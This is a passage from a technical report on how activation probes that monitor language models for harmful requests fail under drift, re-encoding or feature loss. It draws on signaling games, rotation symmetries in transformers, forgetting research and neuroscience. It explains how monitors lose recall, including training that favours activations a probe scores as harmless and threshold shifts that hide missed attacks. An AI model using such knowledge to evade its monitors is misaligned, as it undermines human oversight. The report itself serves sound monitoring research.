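A coarser code, with one signal for state 0 and another for both 1 and 2, is still an equilibrium. The receiver's best response to the shared signal is 1.5, so exaggerating in state 0 would now give the sender a loss of 0.81, which is more than the loss from reporting honestly. The full code is an equilibrium up to γ = 0.5 and the coarser one up to γ = 0.75. Above 0.75, no equilibrium gives the receiver any useful information.

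In ordinary training, this problem doesn't arise between the writer and the native reader because they share one loss. This is still true when developers train a model to be both helpful and harmless, because they combine the two aims into one objective. But if developers penalize the model for high probe scores, the writer and the probe can conflict. Training then favors activations that the probe scores as harmless, whether or not the request is harmless.

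### Distinctions that no act depends on

So far, each state has called for a different act. Suppose instead that a model should give the same refusal to requests for malware and requests for phishing emails. The payoff is then the same whether the writer uses one signal for both or a separate signal for each. A probe that has to tell malware from phishing therefore depends on a distinction that the game neither preserves nor removes.

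Few distinctions in a language model have no effect on its behavior, because every token it produces is part of that behavior. A model that refuses requests for both malware and phishing still needs to tell them apart if its refusals mention what the user asked for. The feature "this conversation is a test" is a harder case. Developers want their models to behave the same way in tests and in real use. The better they succeed, the less the model's behavior depends on this feature, though developers may still want a probe for it.

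In the three-state game, mutation helps the players recover a distinction because using it raises their payoff. But if no act depends on the distinction, nothing counteracts random changes that blur it.

### Telling merging from re-encoding

When a frozen probe does badly, a standard identity can separate merging from re-encoding. Let Y be the true label and h the activation vector. Let q(y|h) be the probability that the probe assigns to label y, and let p(y|h) be the true posterior, the share of cases with label y among all inputs that produce h. The probe's expected log loss is the average of −log q(Y|h). Adding and subtracting log p(Y|h) gives

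E[−log q(Y|h)] = E[−log p(Y|h)] + E[log p(Y|h) − log q(Y|h)]

= H(Y|h) + E_h[KL(p(·|h) ‖ q(·|h))]

The conditional entropy H(Y|h) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the activations h are known. It measures the information missing from h, and no probe can have a lower expected loss. The second term is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true posterior and the probe's probabilities. It is zero if they match and positive otherwise, so it measures the extra loss from the probe's failure to use the information in h correctly.

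Re-encoding leaves the first term alone and raises the second, while merging raises the first. Take the toy probe from the first section, with w = (1, 0) and b = −1, and convert its score s into a probability of harm, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If harmful and harmless requests are equally common, the losses in bits are:

| Activations (harmless; harmful) | Information missing | Frozen probe's mismatch | Frozen probe's loss | Loss of an ideal refit probe |
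|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update: (0, 1); (2, 1) | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Re-encoded: (1, 0); (1, 2) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Merged: (2, 1); (2, 1) | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.17 | 1.00 |

The frozen probe's loss is about as high after re-encoding as after merging. Refitting the probe reduces the loss to zero after re-encoding, but only to 1 bit after merging.

A real refit probe also has some mismatch, so its expected loss is an upper bound on the missing information, and the improvement from refitting is a lower bound on the frozen probe's mismatch. These bounds can be loose. If harmful requests produce activations (0, 0) or (1, 1) and harmless ones produce (0, 1) or (1, 0), all equally often, the activations determine the label completely, yet the best linear probe still has a loss of 1 bit. A refit probe trained on too few labelled examples can also fail on new prompts even though the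 information is present. Developers should therefore measure its loss on held-out examples and try a more flexible probe before concluding that two features have merged.

Rita, Tallec and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, used the same split to study how neural networks learn to communicate. They trained a speaker network to describe objects and a listener network to reconstruct them. If X is the object and M the message, their loss is H(X|M) plus the average KL divergence between the true posterior and the listener's. They call these the information loss and the co-adaptation loss. To estimate the first, they froze the speaker and trained a "probe listener" from scratch, which is the same idea as refitting a probe.

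Their networks trained on 4,000 of a million possible objects. The messages soon identified objects almost unambiguously, including objects outside the training set. The co-adaptation loss kept falling on the training objects but rose on new ones. The speaker's code was informative, but the listener had learned to read it only for familiar objects. An update to a language model might similarly leave the writer and the native reader well matched on the update's own data but not on other kinds of prompts.

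The analogy is limited because the listener's mismatch in their game also contributes to the speaker's training, whereas a probe's mismatch normally doesn't affect the model.

### Whether training erases what it doesn't use

The game doesn't specify what happens to an unused distinction, but research on forgetting gives some evidence. When a network learns a new task, it often gets much worse at an old one. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, proposed measuring forgetting in the network's representations separately from this drop in performance. They fit the best linear classifier for the old task on the activations before the new training, fit another afterwards, and compare the two classifiers' accuracy. According to *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026), they argued that representations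 can partly survive even when accuracy on the old task collapses. The same paper cites a caution from van de Ven and colleagues that a successful probe doesn't show that the network has kept meaningful knowledge of the task.

Later work on image models suggests the same thing. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) examines seven methods for making a classifier forget one class of images. Several reduced its accuracy on that class to zero, yet a linear probe could still identify the class from the activations.

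Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many small features, to track which features disappeared as an image classifier learned new tasks. When they fitted a linear map from the new activations back to the old ones, many of the missing features reappeared, so the network had moved them rather than erased them. As the classifier learned more tasks, however, more features went missing and the map restored them somewhat less well.

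Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, use a toy model to work out which features are most at risk. Each feature i has a direction φ_i in the activations, and a reader with weights w uses them to predict a label. On a new task with learning rate η, the average change in a feature's direction is

Δφ_i = −η (Σ_j γ_j C_ij − β_i) w

Here γ_j = w · φ_j is how strongly the reader relies on feature j, C_ij is how strongly features i and j are active together, and β_i is how well feature i predicts the new label. If feature i never occurs in the new data, C_ij and β_i are zero and its direction doesn't change. If it occurs but doesn't predict the label, β_i is zero but the sum generally isn't, so training changes the feature's direction without rewarding the model for keeping it distinct.

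By this account, an update full of harmful requests whose right answers don't depend on their harmfulness would threaten the feature more than an update with no harmful requests. This contradicts the game's prediction that features move most easily when the update's data rarely involve them. The toy model understates the risk to absent features, though, because it trains each direction separately. In a real network, features share weights, so learning about one can disturb another. When Masip and colleagues put more layers before the reader, some forgetting appeared even for features absent from the new data. Weight decay, a common setting that steadily shrinks all weights, also makes unused features fade.

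Their equation also shows that additional readers can weaken a feature. A later layer that uses a feature helps preserve it, but one that doesn't use it pushes it out of the directions that layer reads. With p readers in a space of m dimensions, as few as m − p dimensions may be left that none of them reads. In the team's experiments, adding readers made active but irrelevant features overlap and fade more.

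For language, the most direct evidence on speed comes from Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which every symbol has several interchangeable expansions, or synonyms, then fine-tuned the models on text that used only half the synonyms. The models soon stopped producing the excluded synonyms almost completely. But when one appeared in a prompt, the models still represented it almost exactly like its permitted equivalents and could use it to predict what came next. That ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

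Re-encoding alone can't explain the decline. Luo and colleagues compared two vectors from the same checkpoint, one for a text with a permitted synonym and one for the same text with an excluded synonym. If the two vectors are nearly identical, re-encoding the symbol changes both in the same way. But the vectors became less similar, so the models were ceasing to represent the excluded synonym as another form of the same symbol.

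A model trained on English and French showed the same order of events. After fine-tuning on English alone, it stopped producing French well before step 100. Its representations of coherent French and word-shuffled French did not pool, or become more alike, until after about step 100. Before then, it could relearn French almost immediately. The delay is less reassuring here than in the artificial language because many fine-tuning runs last far longer than 100 steps. It is unclear how well the step count carries over to large models, and code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters showed the two timescales only in some cases.

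Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss to noise. Each training step uses a random sample of the data, so the weights receive random pushes as well as systematic ones. With Adam, the training algorithm they used, systematic pushes move a weight a distance proportional to ηt in t steps, where η is the learning rate, while random pushes move it about η√t. Halving the learning rate should therefore double the time a systematic change takes but quadruple the time for a random one. The disappearance of excluded synonyms from the output followed the systematic pattern, while the decay of their representations followed the random one.

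Weight decay made the representations degrade sooner, while a penalty for moving away from the original weights delayed or prevented the degradation. In another test, the researchers changed the training loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already improbable enough. The output stopped changing, but the representations degraded just as fast as before.

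## Drift: how a code can change while behavior stays the same

Random changes during training can blur a distinction that no training pressure maintains. They can also give a distinction a new code without weakening it, and if the sender and receiver change together, their performance never falls. Biologists call this neutral drift because selection neither favors nor opposes it.

### Drift between conventions

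*Dynamics in atomic signaling games* (Fox, Touri and Shamma, 2013) studies a finite population in which every agent has a language, meaning a sender rule and a receiver rule. An agent's fitness is its average success in communicating with all the others. In each round, each agent revises its language with a fixed probability. An agent that revises copies the fittest agent, except that with a small probability ε it mutates to a random language.

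They prove that as ε approaches zero, the population spends almost all its time in states where everyone uses the same efficient language, whereas under the replicator dynamics some populations stay in partial pooling forever. Still, the population in their model never settles permanently on one efficient language. With three states and three signals, there are six efficient languages, and by symmetry the population spends an equal share of its time in each in the long run. In a simulation with ten agents and a mutation rate of 20%, the population kept moving from one to another.

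Each of these six languages is a strict equilibrium, so leaving it has a price. Let u(s, r) be the payoff from sender rule s and receiver rule r, as before. A single mutant with rules s′ and r′ can take over a population that uses s and r only if

u(s, r) ≤ ½ [u(s, r′) + u(s′, r)]

The right-hand side is the mutant's average success as a listener to the old senders and as a speaker to the old receivers. If there are as many signals as states and the old language is perfect, the left-hand side is 1 and any change of rule pushes the right-hand side below 1, so a lone mutant always does worse. A switch therefore requires several mutants at about the same time, which becomes rarer as ε falls. Gradient descent has no obvious counterpart to such coincidences, since it tends to reverse a change that raises the loss.

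### A spare signal

Fox and colleagues, however, expect drift to be especially common when the numbers of states and signals don't match, because the resulting ambiguity gives the code ways to drift.

Suppose the sexton of the Old North Church has three lanterns. He hangs one for land and two for sea, but never three, so Revere can start treating three like two without changing the outcome. The sexton can then switch from two lanterns to three on sea nights, which also leaves the outcome unchanged. A spy who knows only that two lanterns mean sea reported every sea night before the switch, but reports none after it.

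The two players can go further. Each row of this table differs from the one above it by a single change:

| Sexton's signals (land; sea) | Revere defends the roads on | Revere defends the shore on | Payoff | Sea nights the spy reports | Land nights the spy reports as sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one; two | one, three | two | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| one; two | one | two, three | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| one; three | one | two, three | 1 | 0% | 0% |
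| one; three | one, two | three | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| two; three | one, two | three | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| two; three | two | one, three | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| two; one | two | one, three | 1 | 0% | 100% |

After six changes, the players have reversed their code without losing a night. With only two signals, they would have had to lose at least once or switch simultaneously. A spare signal makes the equilibrium non-strict, because a player can always change some response or some choice between synonyms without causing a loss.

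The receiver has to be ready for a new signal before the sender uses it. If the sexton starts hanging three lanterns for sea while Revere still takes three to mean land, they fail whenever the British come by sea. Getting ready beforehand doesn't change the payoff, so whether the receiver does so is a matter of chance.

The sexton can also change his signal gradually. If he hangs three lanterns on a share z of sea nights and two on the rest, the payoff is 1 for every z, while the spy's recall is 1 − z. How z changes over time depends on how the players learn. Hu and colleagues prove that, for the urn players, two synonyms can both stay in use indefinitely, in proportions that settle. Each success adds one ball to urns that keep getting fuller, so the proportions change less and less. In the model of Fox and colleagues, mutations stay the same size, so the drift continues. Like the urns, a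 training run with a shrinking learning rate changes in smaller and smaller steps, but a new fine-tuning run usually raises the learning rate again.

### Rotating the residual stream

In a language model, the counterpart of a spare signal is a direction in the residual stream that no feature uses. A more radical change is possible even without spare directions. If every component that writes to the stream applies a rotation Q, and every component that reads from it undoes Q, the network's output stays the same.

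This holds exactly for transformers that use RMSNorm, which divides each activation vector by its length. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves this and uses it to shrink language models. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so rotating before the normalization gives the same result as rotating after it. RMSNorm often has a learned scale for each coordinate as well, but the next weight matrix can absorb these scales. Because each layer adds to a running sum, the same Q has to apply everywhere, from the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into the first vectors, to the output head, which turns the last vector into token scores.

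Some models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates from each one. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so an arbitrary rotation no longer preserves the model's behavior. Rotations that keep this direction fixed still do, and that restriction is minor in a stream with 4,096 dimensions. SliceGPT handles such models by first converting them to an equivalent form that uses RMSNorm.

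Developers already use this freedom on purpose. A few coordinates of a typical residual stream have very large values, which makes it hard to store activations with only 4 bits. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates the stream with a partly random matrix that spreads these values over all coordinates. In the tenth layer of Llama 2 7B, the rotation removed these large values. The rotation doesn't change the model's output, though the rounding that follows can.

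A frozen probe would fail on such a model. In 4,096 dimensions, a direction and its randomly rotated image are nearly perpendicular (the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/64), so the probe would do little better than guess. Because the developers know Q, they can easily repair the probe by replacing its weights w with Qw. Then (Qw) · (Qh) = w · h, so every score matches its original value. Ordinary training leaves no record of which rotation, if any, it has applied.

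There is much less freedom inside an MLP. After the first weight matrix, the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. The simplest is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and so turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees first, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). If we swap the two coordinates instead, we get (−1, 1), which ReLU turns into (0, 1), and swapping back gives (1, 0) as before. For ReLU, the only changes of this kind that always preserve the result are reordering the neurons and multiplying a neuron's output by a positive number while dividing the next weights that use it by the same number. For the smoother functions in most current models, only reordering preserves the result exactly. This is why the QuaRot method has to add an extra operation inside each MLP that runs every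 time the model does, instead of folding the rotation into the weights.

A probe that reads individual neurons after the nonlinearity is therefore better protected against this kind of drift than one that reads the residual stream. In an attention head, the value vectors, which carry the information the head passes on, can rotate freely. The queries and keys, which determine which tokens the head attends to, are less free to rotate, however, in models that encode a token's position by modifying them.

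Rotating the whole residual stream requires changing every matrix that writes to it or reads from it. A LoRA adapter that doesn't change the embedding matrix or the output head can't do this in general, but it has enough rank to rotate a single feature that one matrix writes and another reads. If nothing else uses the new direction, this is the same as the lantern example, with that direction as the spare signal. If another feature already uses it, the matrices that write and read that feature have to change too.

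### A path without a valley

Unlike a two-lantern code, a vector code can rotate gradually. If writers and readers rotate together, performance stays the same throughout, because every intermediate code is also a rotation of the original.

Reflections are a weak exception. Swapping two coordinates of a plane is a reflection, which no gradual rotation within the plane can produce. One extra dimension is enough to make the swap possible, because a half turn around the diagonal between the first two axes swaps them and flips the third.

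What such a turn does to a frozen probe depends on how far it goes. Suppose that the activations for harmless and harmful requests form two clouds with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that their centers are 3 apart. Before the update, the probe's direction w points straight from one center to the other. If the update turns the line between the centers by an angle θ, the distance between them along w shrinks to 3 cos θ. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless score then has mean 3 cos θ and variance 2, so

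AUROC = Φ(3 cos θ / √2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If developers reset the threshold after the update to keep the false-positive rate at a fixed level, the results are:

| Angle of turn | AUROC | Recall at 5% false positives | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.98 | 91% | 75% |
| 30° | 0.97 | 83% | 61% |
| 45° | 0.93 | 68% | 42% |
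| 60° | 0.86 | 44% | 20% |
| 90° | 0.50 | 5% | 1% |

The first 30 degrees hardly affect the AUROC, because the cosine is nearly flat there. Recall at a low false-positive rate falls sooner. At 45 degrees the AUROC is still fairly high, but a monitor limited to 1% false positives misses nearly half the attacks it used to catch. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the same angle can reduce performance more or less than in this example.

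Suppose instead that the update shifts all scores down by one standard deviation, harmless and harmful alike. Their order doesn't change, so the AUROC stays at 0.98. But if developers keep a threshold they set for 5% false positives, recall drops from about 91% to 64%. The false-positive rate also drops, to 0.4%, so the monitor draws fewer complaints while missing more attacks. An equal shift upward would raise false positives to 26%. Developers can correct a pure shift, but not a rotation, by resetting the threshold on ordinary traffic, nearly all of which is harmless.

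### Why training need not follow a free path

The existence of a free path doesn't mean that training will move along it. Let v be the direction in the space of all weights in which a rotation begins to move them. The loss L doesn't change along this direction, so its rate of change there is zero:

∇L · v = 0

The gradient ∇L is thus perpendicular to every free direction, as Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) show in *Neural Mechanics*. This is true for every batch of training data because the symmetry comes from the network's architecture, not the data. Random batch sampling therefore doesn't directly push the weights along v either.

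A toy network illustrates the constraint. It has a writer u = (0.6, 0.2) and a reader r = (0.5, 0.5). Its output is r · u = 0.4, and the target is 1. One step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with a learning rate of 0.1, turns the writer by 1.6 degrees and the reader by 1.3 degrees toward each other. These turns cancel out when weighted by the squared length of each vector, 0.4 for the writer and 0.5 for the reader, so the step improves the fit between the two without turning the pair as a whole.

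This constraint doesn't hold under Adam, because Adam scales the step for each weight separately. Its first step moves every weight by the same amount. In the toy network, that step moves the writer to (0.7, 0.3) and the reader to (0.6, 0.6). The writer turns by 4.8 degrees and the reader doesn't turn, so the turns no longer cancel.

Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026), in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, trained small 16-layer networks with residual connections to recognize handwritten digits. In the networks without a nonlinearity, between 38% and 86% of the size of Adam's updates lay along directions that leave the network's function unchanged. In one run that started from very small weights, the main input direction of each layer turned by 83 to 90 degrees between the end of the first epoch and epoch 15. With ReLU, these directions turned by only 15 to 31 degrees, and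 they turned together.

The researchers also removed the free component from every update in the linear network. The layers' directions stayed largely aligned until the intervention stopped, then started to drift apart again. This is good evidence that the free component caused the drift. The drift did affect behavior temporarily, since accuracy without the intervention fell from 92% to 61% at epoch 15 before recovering, and the intervention prevented this fall.

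A transformer's stream can rotate as a whole, even though nonlinearity prevents one layer's coordinates from turning freely against another's. The transformer's MLP has a second weight matrix between its neurons and the stream, and this matrix can absorb the rotation. Jeong and colleagues' ReLU networks instead add each neuron's output straight to the stream, so the stream inherits the neurons' fixed axes. Results from these networks therefore don't establish that transformers are safe from drift. The drift experiments also used a single run for each network, and the team hasn't checked whether the same drift occurs during the training of large language models.

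The training algorithm may also affect drift. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) show in *ARO* that several newer alternatives to Adam, such as Muon and SOAP, amount to rotating the gradient into other coordinates, taking an Adam-like step there, and rotating the result back. The axes of these coordinates depend on the gradient instead of being fixed in advance. Whether features drift less under these algorithms is an open question.

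Two other causes of movement, weight decay and the finite size of training steps, affect the scale of a code more clearly than its direction. Weight decay pulls weights toward zero, but it doesn't push them to rotate, because a rotation leaves the length of every weight vector unchanged. It does act along a different free direction, in which a writer's weights grow and its reader's shrink. Any training step along the tangent of a circle ends slightly outside the circle. Kunin and colleagues derive equations for both effects that closely match the measured weights of an image classifier.

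Random sampling can also cause drift, because it adds noise to the gradient. In *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that for a broad class of symmetries, this noise moves the weights systematically along the free direction until they reach a unique fixed point. The drift in Fox and colleagues' model has no such endpoint and wanders between languages.

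Large steps can have a similar effect. When the learning rate is high, training often reaches the edge of stability, where the weights oscillate from step to step around a smoother path. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) analyzes this in a network with one writer weight u and one reader weight v, whose output depends only on the product uv. With infinitely small steps, u² − v² never changes. At the edge of stability, the oscillations push it toward zero, so the two weights become closer in size. When the oscillations stop, any remaining difference generally persists.

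A change of scale can make a probe with a frozen threshold miss more harmful inputs. In the earlier example of two clouds, harmless scores center on 0 and harmful ones on 3. If the writer's output halves and the reader's weights double, the network's behavior and the AUROC of 0.98 stay the same. But the harmful scores then center on 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so recall at the old threshold falls from 91% to 39%.

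### Turning while the function changes

A network trained by plain gradient descent with small steps may rotate more than the argument so far suggests. That argument implies almost no rotation, but it does not cover what happens while the network is learning something new.

Emmy Noether proved that, in a certain kind of physical system, every continuous symmetry has a corresponding quantity that never changes. Kunin and colleagues derive a similar rule for neural networks. When we apply their formula to a rotation, the conserved quantity is zero whatever the weights are, so it places no constraint on the angle of the code.

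Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, analyze a two-layer linear network that computes UVᵀx from the input x, where U and V are two-by-two matrices. The network has four independent symmetries but only three independent conserved quantities. Rotation of the hidden layer is the symmetry with no conserved quantity of its own. The three conserved quantities and the four entries of UVᵀ together fix seven numbers, but the network has eight weights, so one degree of freedom remains. The network's function can therefore change and then return to what it was, leaving the hidden code rotated.

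Suppose that U and V both start as the identity matrix, so that the network returns its input unchanged. Training first makes the network stretch the horizontal axis by about a fifth and compress the vertical one, then do the same along the two diagonals. It then undoes the first change and finally the second. Every step follows the gradient and is perpendicular to the free directions. At the end, the network's function is within half a percent of where it began, but the hidden layer has turned by about 1.2 degrees. If the cycle is repeated, with small corrections to the function, the turns add up, and nearly 80 cycles produce a right angle. A falling cat lands on its feet by the same principle, turning over by changing its shape even though it has no angular momentum throughout the fall.

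A series of updates to a monitored model may therefore rotate a code even if the model ends up behaving as it did at the start. In the example, the rotation per cycle is proportional to the square of the changes in the function, so small updates rotate the code very little. The direction of rotation depends on the order of the changes, and rotations from unrelated updates would partly cancel.

Plain gradient descent has no bias toward any particular rotation of a code. According to *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021), rotating the hidden layers of a deep linear network before training simply rotates its path under gradient flow in the same way. So if something moves the network away from its current code, training has no tendency to bring it back.

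### Which probes survive a change of coordinates

Rotation is one way to change the code without changing the output, and there might be stranger ones that no linear probe could follow. For the last layer, Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, show that there are not. They consider two models that give every token the same score on every input. The models' final activations h and h′ can then differ only by an affine map,

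h′ = Mh + c

where M is an invertible matrix and c a fixed vector. (This requires that the activations and the output head both use all available dimensions, and c can differ from zero only if the output head has a bias.) Such a map can rotate, stretch, skew and shift the activations, but it can't bend them or merge two different vectors.

The proof starts from the output head, which multiplies the final activation h by a matrix Λ with one row per token. If Λ has full rank, we can recover h from the token scores, so models with the same scores must have final activations that carry the same information and are linearly related.

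Every linear probe on the old model then has an exact counterpart on the new one. If the old probe has weights w, the new one has weights (M⁻¹)ᵀw and an adjusted constant, and gives every input the same score as before. A truly silent update can therefore break a frozen linear probe at the last layer, but a refit linear probe will still have the information it needs. Because h can be recovered from the token scores, developers could also rewrite a last-layer probe as a formula that takes those scores as input. That version would keep working after any silent update, since the update leaves the scores unchanged.

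We can use the same argument to find which kinds of probe are safe to refit. Lee and Kondor prove that if a simple family of probes contains a counterpart for each of its members after any affine map, it must consist of polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are the first useful case, followed by quadratic probes, which can also multiply two coordinates together. Probes limited to a few chosen coordinates don't qualify, because a feature that lies along two coordinates in one code can spread over hundreds in another.

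Lee and Kondor tested this on synthetic 64-dimensional data, using 20 random changes of coordinates. When they converted a full quadratic probe to the new coordinates by formula, its scores matched the old ones to within rounding error. The R² of a probe restricted to the 50 terms that had mattered most in the old coordinates fell to about −18, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

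A frozen probe's score depends only on the component of the activations along the probe's direction w, so the code can change in any direction perpendicular to w without affecting the score. A set of 11 probes depends on at most 11 directions. Lee and Kondor used this to move probes between separately trained models, which differ far more than a model and its update. They fitted a linear map to the relevant directions using unlabeled texts, then transferred probes from Qwen 2.5 7B to Mistral 7B. The map worked much better for some safety features than for others. The AUROC for toxic text fell only from 0.98 to 0.93, but the AUROC for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, fell from 0.97 to 0.67.

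Two limits of the theorem matter for monitoring. First, real updates change the output at least slightly. Second, in the approximate version of the theorem, the possible error depends on how strongly the output head responds to each direction. A feature along a direction to which the head responds weakly can therefore change a lot with little effect on the token scores.

The more serious limit is that the exact result applies only to the last layer, while safety probes often read a middle layer. Lee and Kondor expect the symmetries there to be weaker, richer or only approximate. The many nonlinear steps between a middle layer and the output can discard information, so two models with identical output may differ in that layer by more than a change of coordinates. One may carry a feature there that the other has lost, as long as no later layer used it.

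## Drift in brains and in small trained networks

This report has so far used mathematics and simple models to argue that a code can change while behavior stays the same. Neuroscientists have recorded this in living animals and call it representational drift. The neural activity that accompanies a familiar stimulus or action changes over days or weeks, although the animal performs as well as before.

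### A maze and a set of smells

For *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) trained five mice to run through a T-shaped maze in virtual reality. The walls at the start were white if the reward was on the left and black if it was on the right. Once the mice made few mistakes, the team imaged neurons in their posterior parietal cortex, which helps turn what an animal sees into movement, and tracked the same cells for about a month.

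On any one day, each neuron tended to fire at a particular place in the maze, and together the neurons covered the whole route. Their individual roles changed over the weeks. About 29% of active neurons distinguished left trials from right trials on a given day, but only about 2% did so on every day the team could identify them. The population as a whole hardly changed. A linear decoder (the neuroscientists' counterpart of a probe) worked equally well each day if the team refitted it, because the left-right distinction had moved among the neurons without merging with something else.

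The team's frozen decoders lost accuracy over days but stayed above chance for more than a week. Neurons mostly gained or lost a preference for one kind of trial, and fewer than 5% reversed it. The accuracy of a frozen decoder of such a population therefore falls toward chance, whereas widespread reversals would make the decoder consistently wrong.

The mice seem to need this area for the task. When the team silenced it in other mice, performance fell from about 85% correct to just above chance. Silencing can also affect neighboring areas, but the result makes it likely that another part of the brain reads the drifting code and must somehow work despite the drift.

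A decoder that used the 20 least consistent neurons did better for most of the trial than one that used the 20 most consistent, even several days after the team had fitted it. If the same trade-off between stability and accuracy exists in language models, developers who choose a probe's inputs for stability will give up some accuracy from the start.

Drift was greater in the piriform cortex, which receives signals about smells. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020) implanted electrodes in six mice and presented four or eight odors every eight days for 32 days. A linear classifier that used neural activity from the first 200 milliseconds after a sniff identified the odor correctly 74% of the time on the day of training and 33% of the time on day 32. Guessing would give 25%.

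Codes for odors that the mice smelled often drifted much more slowly. The code for odors presented daily rotated by 0.4 degrees a day, compared with 0.9 for unfamiliar odors presented every eight days. When daily exposure ended, the codes for the familiar odors drifted as fast as the others. The team also paired one odor with a foot shock. The mice kept fleeing from it for the rest of the experiment, but its code drifted about as fast as those of neutral odors. The pairing took only eight presentations in one session, so this is a mild test of whether codes for important odors drift more slowly.

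The stable flight response is weaker evidence of co-adaptation than the maze, because mice may recognize smells without the piriform cortex. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports that responses in the bulb, one step closer to the nose, stay fairly stable over months. The bulb also sends signals to several other regions. If the flight response relies on one of those, no region that reads the piriform cortex had to adapt to its drift.

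Features can also drift at different rates within one brain area. *Differential stability of task variable representations in retrosplenial cortex* tested classifiers from the first day over the next four days. The classifiers for the animal's surroundings and for the outcome of a trial stayed the most accurate, while those for the animal's choice of movement lost accuracy faster. We may therefore learn little about one probe by testing another at the same layer.

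### How much a readout has to change

Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, reanalyzed the recordings from four of the maze mice. They asked how much a downstream reader would have to change to keep up. Let z_d be the neural activity on day d, x_d the quantity to decode, such as the mouse's position, and M_d the decoder's weights on that day. They chose the weights for all days together to minimize

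(1 − λ) Σ_d ‖x_d − M_dᵀz_d‖² + λ Σ_d ‖M_(d+1) − M_d‖²

The first sum is the decoding error, and the second penalizes changes in the weights from one day to the next. The formula gives a separate decoder for each day when λ = 0 and a single decoder for all days as λ approaches 1.

The single decoder did only somewhat worse than the daily ones. To match the daily decoders, the weights had to change by about 12 to 25% per session. The researchers also tried a simple learning rule, a form of stochastic gradient descent that adjusts each weight after every error. It kept up with the drift by changing the weights about 10% a day. In a simulation where the code drifted at random, the same rule had to change them by 93% a day.

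Real drift was easier to follow because much of it lay along directions in which the neurons' activity already varied from trial to trial. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect alignment, its alignment was 0.36 with these directions and 0.15 with the directions that encode the mouse's position. The second value is small but above chance, so a fixed readout eventually fails.

Rule and colleagues fitted the single decoder to data from all the days on which they tested it. Its good performance shows that a fairly stable readout existed, but not that anyone could have found it in advance, as a frozen probe would require. When Schoonover and colleagues tried to predict ahead, training their classifier on several earlier days did not improve its performance on later ones.

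The learning rule was also supervised, since it received the mouse's true position after each estimate. A native reader in a language model also gets an error signal whenever the feature it reads affects the training loss. But neurons deep in the brain may have no such signal, and a reader may need to follow a drifting code for long periods without correction.

### A reader that teaches itself

*Self-healing codes* (Rule and O'Leary, 2022) shows how a reader can follow a drifting code by training on its own output as if it were correct. The lantern code is a simple version of this.

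Suppose the sexton has 100 lanterns in a row and lights all of them for sea and none for land. Each week he reverses the meaning of a different ten. Revere follows the majority, and nobody tells him whether he was right. On the first sea night after a change, 90 lanterns indicate sea and 10 indicate land, so Revere defends the shore. He notices that the same ten lanterns disagree with his decision every night and starts reading them the other way round. After ten weeks, the sexton has reversed the entire code and Revere has not made a mistake. A spy who keeps using the original code is right for four weeks, faces a tie in the fifth and is always wrong after that.

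The method needs both redundancy and slow drift. If the sexton reverses 60 of the 100 lanterns in one week, the majority misleads Revere. He then "corrects" the 40 that hadn't changed, after which all 100 agree on the wrong answer and he can't detect the mistake from the signal. With only one lantern, even the slowest change would mislead him, because he would have no others to check it against.

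In Rule and O'Leary's model, 100 neurons encode a position on a circular track. Each neuron fires most at one position, and the ranges over which they fire overlap. A reader neuron computes a weighted sum of their activity x, and its firing rate y is an exponential function of that sum. The reader neuron initially fires at one place on the track. Rule and O'Leary then replaced the input neurons' tuning one neuron at a time, 200 times in all, so the whole code changed twice.

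With fixed weights, the reader fires less and less but still responds most to the same place, because its firing depends on many inputs being active together and random changes rarely create another such combination elsewhere. Many real neurons adjust their sensitivity to keep their activity near a set level, a process called homeostasis. Adding only homeostasis to the model restores the firing rate for a while, but once most inputs have changed, the reader comes to respond most to a new, random place.

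The successful version also changes the individual weights w, according to

Δw ∝ e(⟨xy⟩ − cw) − dw

Here e measures how far the variability of the reader's firing has fallen below its original level, ⟨xy⟩ is the average product of each input's activity with the reader's own, and c and d set how fast weights decay. The rule does not use the true position. If an input that used to fire at the reader's preferred place starts firing elsewhere, the reader's response weakens, so e rises above zero and learning begins. The other inputs still make the reader fire at about the right place, so any input that has recently started to fire there has a high average product with the reader's output and gains weight, while the one that left loses weight. When the response is back to normal, e returns to zero and learning nearly stops.

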